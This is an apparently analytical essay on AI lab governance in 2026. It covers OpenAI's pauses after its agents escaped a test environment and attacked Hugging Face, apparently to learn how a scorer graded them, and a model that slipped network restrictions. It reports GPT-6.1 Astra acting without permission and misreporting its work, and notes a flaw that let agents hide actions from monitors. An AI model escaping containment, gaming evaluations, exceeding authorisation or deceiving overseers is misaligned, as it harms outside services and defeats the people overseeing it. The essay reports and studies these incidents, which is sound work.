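OpenAI stopped some of its own work in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

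OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". As it moved research jobs onto more secure systems, it gave priority to those for safety and alignment. It also estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power they use when running. This differs from the 20% that Superalignment failed to get, because it covers only the models OpenAI monitors and is used to monitor them rather than for open-ended research. But it means OpenAI could find large amounts of computing power for safety after a serious failure.

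The new rules also gave some employees the power to stop a model. If the monitors detect a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They don't have to convince someone senior that the danger is real before stopping the run, as a worried engineer ordinarily would.

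The rule was tested early, on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most urgent kind, that was well over the 30 minutes allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools.

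This second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI first had teams of agents try to escape from the strengthened systems. Some got out and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

During the pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. It had planned to release Astra in October. In internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, because OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to go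 beyond what its user has authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI announced this the day before its developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But it gave up only an update and kept its main product. It still offered the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that this model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. It also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model as the shelved one.

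### Staff influence and outside pressure

In its August account, OpenAI gave reasons for the first pause but didn't say who proposed it or whether anyone objected. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. The Deep View reported that he also said the decision did not result from one incident, and that OpenAI's most powerful models were advancing faster than expected and showing "various degrees of misalignment". If that is true, the researchers who measured the misalignment gave him his reason to pause.

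Those researchers had a powerful ally in Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September he warned publicly that the risks from AI would grow and that a main tool for checking models' behaviour was becoming less effective. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until companies agreed on shared standards. In 2024, most of the people at OpenAI who said such things had lost their influence or left.

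OpenAI also faced strong pressure from outside. By 24 July, three days after it admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). That month, more than 1,000 employees of the large AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), which gave it good reason to avoid another scandal.

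The outside pressure explains the August pause fairly well, because everyone knew about the attack and OpenAI had to be seen doing something. It explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because the public did not know how the model had done in internal tests. OpenAI could have released it and waited for customers to find the faults. Employees ran those tests and set the standard for passing, and they very likely influenced the decision to shelve the model. Nobody has said whether Jain could have blocked the release alone or had to persuade Altman.

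The race to the top does not explain the August pause well either. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Competition from Anthropic may even have made OpenAI's later restraint harder. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

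Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. The firm with the best model earns the most money, and a competitor can take advantage of any delay. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but it also decides which systems those are. Its safety staff therefore have influence only while its leaders choose to listen to them.

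### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an observer who said the three had been central to OpenAI's most important safety work that summer, including the staff petition, the outside investigation of the attack and an effort to get labs to agree on standards for keeping models' reasoning readable.

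OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, but they called this a pretext. Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. They also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues into silence, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

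OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not explain how. Companies need to protect secrets, and the three may have broken a rule together, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without the evidence.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR, but it did not. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production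 safeguards, though they had not verified this. In November OpenAI included METR in its programme of embedded assessments.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the people who remain have learned that talking to outside evaluators can be risky. Shortly before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but was "very happy" that it allowed him to say so.

### The costs of staying

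Hirschman's worry that the most concerned members leave first fits what happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He said they had not coordinated their departures but were "individually giving up", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. OpenAI later had worried staff again, such as Balesni, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. New recruits can replace the people who leave, but they take time to gain the trust and standing that Sutskever had.

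The public evidence on whether staying works is skewed in both directions. People who resign in frustration give interviews, while an engineer who persuades her manager to fix a monitor usually can't talk about it, so staying may work more often than it appears to from outside. It may also fail more often than OpenAI's account of its pauses suggests, because the company has no reason to list the pauses it decided against.

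A researcher who stays must also accept limits on what she can say. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what the company considered appropriate. Leaving did not always free people to speak, because until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the shares of those who criticised it. These limits weaken the argument that researchers should stay because insiders know more. If a researcher learns of a danger and her managers ignore it, she may be unable to warn anyone else without losing her job.

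Her presence can also make the company look safer than it is. When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it could tell recruits, officials and the public that some of the field's best-known researchers were working on the problem with a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI benefited from the announcement immediately, but the researchers never got most of the chips. Even sincere support can have this effect. The observer thezvi quotes says the three fired researchers used to defend OpenAI against criticism they thought unfair. Such a defence is convincing because it comes from people who also criticise the company.

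These drawbacks depend largely on the job. An engineer who can stop a training run when an alarm goes off doesn't need to win an argument each time, and she lends the company little prestige. A well-known scientist who has been publicly promised a lot of resources but doesn't control the budget has to keep arguing for them, and she lends the company much more prestige. She would benefit from asking for terms she can check, such as a minimum number of chips every quarter, and deciding before she starts what she will do if the company misses it. If Superalignment had agreed on such a minimum with OpenAI in July 2023, Leike would have known by that autumn whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

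## Leaving without selling a rival model

Ilya Sutskever had led a safety team at OpenAI that never got most of the computing power it was promised. In June 2024, a month after his departure became public, he founded a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Hetzner (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier, soon after Anthropic's founders, and started a nonprofit to do safety research. Neither man competed with Anthropic and OpenAI for customers, but Sutskever did compete with them to build more powerful AI.

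### One goal and no customers

In its founding statement, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI planned to work on safety and capability together, and to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The founders expected to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, which would let them "scale in peace".

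The plan removes two pressures that had weakened safety work at other labs. Sutskever's old team competed for chips with teams that had models to launch, whereas SSI had no launches to prepare. Anthropic held back the first Claude only until a competitor released a chatbot. A lab with no customers to lose has less reason to respond to a rival's release.

SSI still has a reason to hurry. Suppose its researchers find a training method that makes a model much more capable, and think they need a year to understand the risks. Nobody is waiting to buy the model, but the researchers may fear that OpenAI will find the same method within six months. SSI's promise to move as fast as possible suggests that its founders never meant to stop competing on capabilities. They also didn't explain how they would judge whether safety was "ahead", or name anyone outside the company who could check.

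### What the investors expect

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Alphabet was among the investors, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Google's parent company therefore appears to own part of a lab whose founder helped set up OpenAI as an alternative to Google.

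In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" and a partnership that would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA didn't give the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. That would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion, the figure Singh takes from The Economist, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion.

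SSI has no revenue, so its investors are paying for what it might become. If they think it has a one in ten chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing, a $32 billion price makes sense only if success would make it worth at least $320 billion. Few companies reach that value without selling something many people want. The money therefore postpones commercial pressure until it runs out or the investors lose patience. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, though it named no source.

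Nvidia can profit sooner than the other investors, because SSI will need its chips. Globes expects much of the money to return to Nvidia that way. The two companies will also work together on designing Nvidia's computing platforms. Before investing, Nvidia obtained what it called "rare access" to SSI's research. So the only outsider publicly known to have examined that research closely is a supplier that earns more when labs train larger models, and it would have looked for different things than a safety evaluator.

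SSI has stayed independent, reportedly turning down an offer from Meta to buy it. But Gross left in July 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and Sutskever is now chief executive and runs the company with Levy. It had more than 50 employees by August 2026. Sutskever had spent a year at OpenAI gathering evidence for a board that could dismiss the chief executive, but SSI has not publicly explained who could dismiss Sutskever from the same role.

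### Why rivals have little to copy

In its first two years SSI published no research, and for most of that time its website held little more than the founding statement and a recruitment notice, according to 机器之心. Dario Amodei's race to the top can't work under these conditions. A recruit who prefers SSI can't tell OpenAI which safety practice persuaded her, because she hasn't seen any. Other labs have no SSI testing policy to copy and no SSI papers to build on. SSI also hasn't shown that a careful lab can survive in the market, because it hasn't entered it.

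Other founders could see from SSI that a famous researcher can raise billions without a product. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", new research labs of this general kind, founded over two years with a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI is among the best known and may have made the others easier to fund, though investors were so keen on AI that they might have funded them anyway. If other founders did follow SSI's example, they learned a way to finance a lab but no particular way to make it safe.

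Secrecy has an advantage for someone who fears a race. Four of Anthropic's founders helped publish the scaling laws, which any competitor could then use. SSI can avoid speeding up its competitors by keeping better training methods secret, but if it also keeps better safety methods secret, the models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will be no safer. In the earlier worked example, the chance that each rival copies the new lab's practices, *q*, would then be close to zero. SSI would have to justify itself almost entirely by building a safe superintelligence before someone else builds an unsafe one, or by publishing its safety work in time.

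Sutskever thinks a small lab can win that way. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was returning to research. He thought more data and chips would still help, but doubted they would produce another leap like those of the previous decade. If he is right, a lab with a better idea could overtake one with far more computing power, though SSI has since sought much more computing power itself.

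In the same interview he moved away from the original plan. He said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. Even a lab that aimed straight for superintelligence would release it in stages. Releasing in stages is sensible, since a first release that was already superhuman would leave nobody time to find its faults. The argument is also close to OpenAI's long-standing defence of its own releases. A lab that releases models in stages has to deal with launches, users and comparisons with competitors, which SSI's founders had hoped to avoid.

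SSI's first release seemed close in August 2026. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in the company, said on a podcast that SSI planned to launch its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in SSI, announced that he had just received access to the most important new model of the year, but didn't name it. SSI was rumoured to have a model that keeps learning after training. If so, evaluators would face a new difficulty, because a model that passes a test in March may have changed by June. But SSI still appears to have released nothing by early December, and some of the model's loudest praise came from investors who would profit from the excitement.

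### Christiano's nonprofit

Christiano was one of the main inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and ran its language model alignment team. In April 2021 he announced in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC began with theoretical research on how to make an AI model try to do what people want. Theory needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so Christiano could do without the investors that Anthropic's founders needed.

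ARC later set up a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities for OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano told TIME that the argument for such tests was strong enough to interest labs on its own, but that his good relations with people at both companies made access particularly easy. Someone who had never worked at either company might have waited much longer. Christiano also thought labs needed outside pressure, some of it from people nobody would see as "lab partisans".

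The testing team became METR, a separate nonprofit with which Christiano is no longer affiliated. According to MATS's *Paul Christiano*, he had already designed the scheme behind Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and he now advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a US government agency. An executive at a frontier lab would have a far more awkward conflict of interest in that job.

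METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on assessing risks, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, four of those companies took part in its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside a lab could escape the lab's control. Anthropic could hardly have done this study, because Google and OpenAI would not let a competitor inspect the agents that help build their next models.

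### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations. In 2024 it and the research institute RAND received support through a charitable funding initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR does not charge labs for its assessments, since an evaluator that depends on a lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. But it accepts free use of their models for evaluations and its other research.

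Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, has acknowledged that this creates conflicting incentives. She explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was then open to donations from individual lab employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and that such gifts had to stay below half of its funding. METR seems to have tightened the rule since then. According to its donation page, it now refuses any gift made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This may cost METR money, because some of the people most willing to fund AI safety research work at those companies.

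Donors could in principle pay for the computing that METR now gets free. But however carefully METR chooses its donors, it still needs a lab's consent to access its unreleased models and internal records or to talk to its staff.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The clearest record of what that consent is worth comes from the investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms in unusual detail. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set several limits:

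- It chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- It excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack.
- It did not let them run the model behind about 95% of the agents, which it had shut down and locked away from its own researchers too.
- It could remove any non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning.

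The investigators had some bargaining power. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 records of what individual agents had done. After their draft reports pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice asked them back and eventually supplied about 1,300 records. A published complaint about missing evidence would have embarrassed the company, which may be one reason it shared more. With the larger set, the investigators could trace most of the agents' messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work.

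Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI even for the analysis, because the AI agents that read most of the records ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The researchers found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They checked what they could by hand, but admitted that they had to trust it to a substantial extent.

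They also acknowledged that if their report treated OpenAI harshly, other companies might refuse to let investigators in after the next accident. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A researcher who has left a lab no longer has to please its chief executive, but if her work requires the lab's data, she still has to consider whether the lab will give her access again.

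According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argued for a more thorough investigation, in which outsiders would also try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. OpenAI's terms covered what the agents did but mostly left out the causes and the fixes, although METR and Redwood Research tested some of the company's safeguards later that autumn.

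A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted labs to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes, or lawmakers to require it. The criticism of the terms is fair, but METR published them, so readers could see how limited the investigation was. Without the investigation, readers would have had only OpenAI's version.

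### What a nonprofit gives up

METR can report that a model is dangerous, but it can't withhold the model from release, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. It also can't prove to a sceptical executive that a lab with strict safety rules can make money. Its influence depends on labs, governments or the public acting on its findings.

Owning models also makes some research much easier. Anthropic could train a model specifically to investigate its own intrusions, whereas METR's investigators couldn't question the main model in the OpenAI case. But Anthropic was investigating its own failure shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. METR's findings are easier to believe for anyone who doesn't already trust Anthropic, which is partly why Anthropic has invited METR in.

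The nonprofit's advantage is clearest in its effect on the race between labs. METR doesn't train frontier models, so no lab has to release something sooner to keep up with it. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano argued that even someone working full-time to speed up AI would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the effort on alignment. His argument fits a researcher at a small nonprofit much better than it fits Anthropic, now that Anthropic is one of the leading labs.

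When asked how his research might turn out to have made the world worse, Christiano suggested that it could give "social cover" to irresponsible projects, or that alignment techniques could make AI more useful and so bring dangerous models sooner. METR risks providing such cover whenever a lab advertises an outside review after keeping its scope narrow. Christiano's own career gives some support to the concern about making AI more useful, since OpenAI used human feedback to turn a language model into ChatGPT, though he worked on that technique before he left.

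### How far the comparison goes

Christiano and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI within months of each other, but for different reasons. Christiano said he left mainly to return to theoretical research, which he had trained for, and that he would probably have done so sooner if a colleague's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. Amodei had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. A founder who has just taken a dozen of a company's staff probably can't expect it to let him test its models, the way someone who left on good terms can.

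Their choices also affected each other. Christiano said that the departure of so many people he talked to made staying at OpenAI less useful. Anthropic then became one of the two labs most interested in ARC's tests, and the first to adopt a version of his policy, so Anthropic may deserve credit for some of ARC's influence. A researcher who starts an institute today can't assume that a friendly lab will try her ideas. But she may not need one, because OpenAI admitted METR's investigators in July 2026 after an attack it could not keep secret. That was six weeks before Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic.

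## Pressure from staff, the press and governments

METR's visit to OpenAI followed a public scandal rather than a competitor's example. Employees, journalists and public officials have forced other changes at AI companies without training models themselves. If they can do this reliably, a researcher who distrusts her lab has less reason to found another competing company.

### Google staff and Project Maven

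In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, in which AI would label objects in drone footage for American military analysts. Journalists revealed the work the following March. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees then signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to end the work because "Google should not be in the business of war", and that a dozen resigned. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that on 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

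The staff made Google give up business it wanted. Managers had told them that the deal was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). Project Maven continued. Another contractor took over Google's part and ran some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, with the approval of Google's internal ethics reviewers. Employees who didn't want to build targeting tools got most of what they asked for, but the protest didn't keep such tools from the military, as some had hoped it would.

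Google's wider pledge against AI for weapons lasted until February 2025. In spring 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. This time Google's leaders refused to back down. Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

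Staff had less influence by then. A former employee who resigned over Maven attributed this to layoffs, and said that Google had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. Some employees never heard about the 2026 letter. Refusing the Pentagon's terms had also become riskier for Google, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for rejecting them.

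Pressure had more effect at OpenAI that spring. Employees protested against its own Pentagon deal, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, though OpenAI had published only a small part of the text. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had angered customers as well as staff, and the customers could switch to Anthropic, which had refused the same terms. A competitor can therefore strengthen outside pressure on other labs, even if they never copy it.

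### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an exit agreement. According to the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

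Piper published her findings within days of the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. On 18 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so if people declined to sign. He called the provision a mistake and said that he "did not know this was happening". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

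Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that these papers gave the company sweeping powers over people's shares. He may not have read every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about these powers, but he could have found out a year earlier.

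OpenAI had a rule for five years that threatened to take back people's shares over critical remarks, and dropped it within days of the rule becoming public. The company says it never carried out the threat, so it gave up little. Keeping the rule could have badly hurt hiring, because recruits would be unlikely to accept shares as pay if they thought OpenAI could take them back for criticizing it.

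Former staff spoke more freely afterwards. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief criticising OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Fortune (2025) reported. One, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov's new job gave him an income that OpenAI couldn't threaten, but it also gave OpenAI's defenders a reason to discount what he said.

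### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct. If an engineer believed that her lab's next model would help amateurs make a biological weapon, but no law forbade its release, she would not be reporting a crime, and the lab could fire her for going to the press.

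Lawmakers responded slowly. California's 2025 AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). In Congress, Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that comes closer to what the thirteen wanted. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. Under the bill, the engineer in the example could report the model even if its release was legal.

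In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate using a procedure that any single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

Even under a good law, an employee would still have to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will notice. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October face a similar difficulty.

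### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. Former employees and civil society groups wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. They could not stop the plan themselves, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged it in court.

OpenAI conceded the main point in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The detailed terms followed in October.

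| | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | A new public benefit corporation would run itself | The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors |
| The nonprofit's stake | Shares, at a value set by financial advisers | About a quarter of the shares |
| The nonprofit's role | Charitable work in fields such as health and education | Charitable work, plus a safety committee that can halt the release of a model |

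Of the changes in this section, this one required an AI company to give up the most. The committee's power to stop a release resembles the veto that Amodei reportedly asked for in 2020 and Altman refused. However, the attorneys general did not restore the original structure. OpenAI no longer caps its investors' returns, and nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the corporation when the new terms took effect. A committee drawn from the same small group may hesitate to block a product that the company badly wants to sell.

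It is hard to know how much the former employees and civil society groups contributed. The twelve former employees filed their brief less than a month before OpenAI changed its plan. Two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and insider accounts about the company's leadership and safety record, but Nolan (2025) reported on it only in June. That was too late to influence the decision in May, although the attorneys general could have used it in the months of negotiation that followed. Most likely, the threat to OpenAI came from the officials, and the critics gave them evidence and made it embarrassing for them to do nothing.

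### A letter from inside the labs

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

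The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but did not say when anyone should use it. One such tool might check how much computing power each lab uses to have AI improve AI. If every lab could see that the others were keeping to a limit, none would have to fear that its own restraint was helping a rival.

This modest request drew unusually senior signatories, including Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praised the organisers for separating preparation from an immediate slowdown and for not spelling out the worst dangers, so that people with different views could sign.

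The letter's signatories had different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter showed politicians that people inside the labs were worried, but not which policy they would support.

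Anthropic welcomed the letter, and OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing AI development. Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. The Maven protesters had opposed their managers over a contract that the managers could cancel. The signatories of 2026 included many managers, who asked someone else to act because they believed no company could do it alone. They did not threaten to resign, so officials could ignore them without losing any engineers, and their influence came from their knowledge of AI research.

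### What Washington did

The federal government can take a frontier model off the market, which no open letter or good example has done. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month, after members of both parties demanded to know their legal basis and a legal technology company sued, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The department kept the right to reconsider. Anthropic had been asking for rules, but officials used this power without a published standard, which gives labs little idea of what they must do to comply.

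After the July letter, the White House chose a much lighter approach. President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" early in September. On the 29th he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers of protection that each company promises to have:

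- Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the rest.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or set a testing method. A company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord. The signatories say only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump described the arrangement as self-policing.

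The accord also leaves out most of what the employees asked for. Its four layers help a company control its own models, but they give nobody the means to slow all the labs at once. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings may expose them to antitrust claims, because plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Trump has since set up a group of officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

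### Binding laws in the states

California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed safety laws for frontier AI. Together, these laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires audits. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California has also created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The White House accord leaves companies to decide who qualifies as an auditor.

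California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Florida has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Neither case has produced a ruling on how far a state can restrain a lab.

The technology industry and the White House have pushed for federal preemption, in which national rules override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an order that December, Trump set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome.

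Colorado's experience shows that a binding law can also be fragile. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

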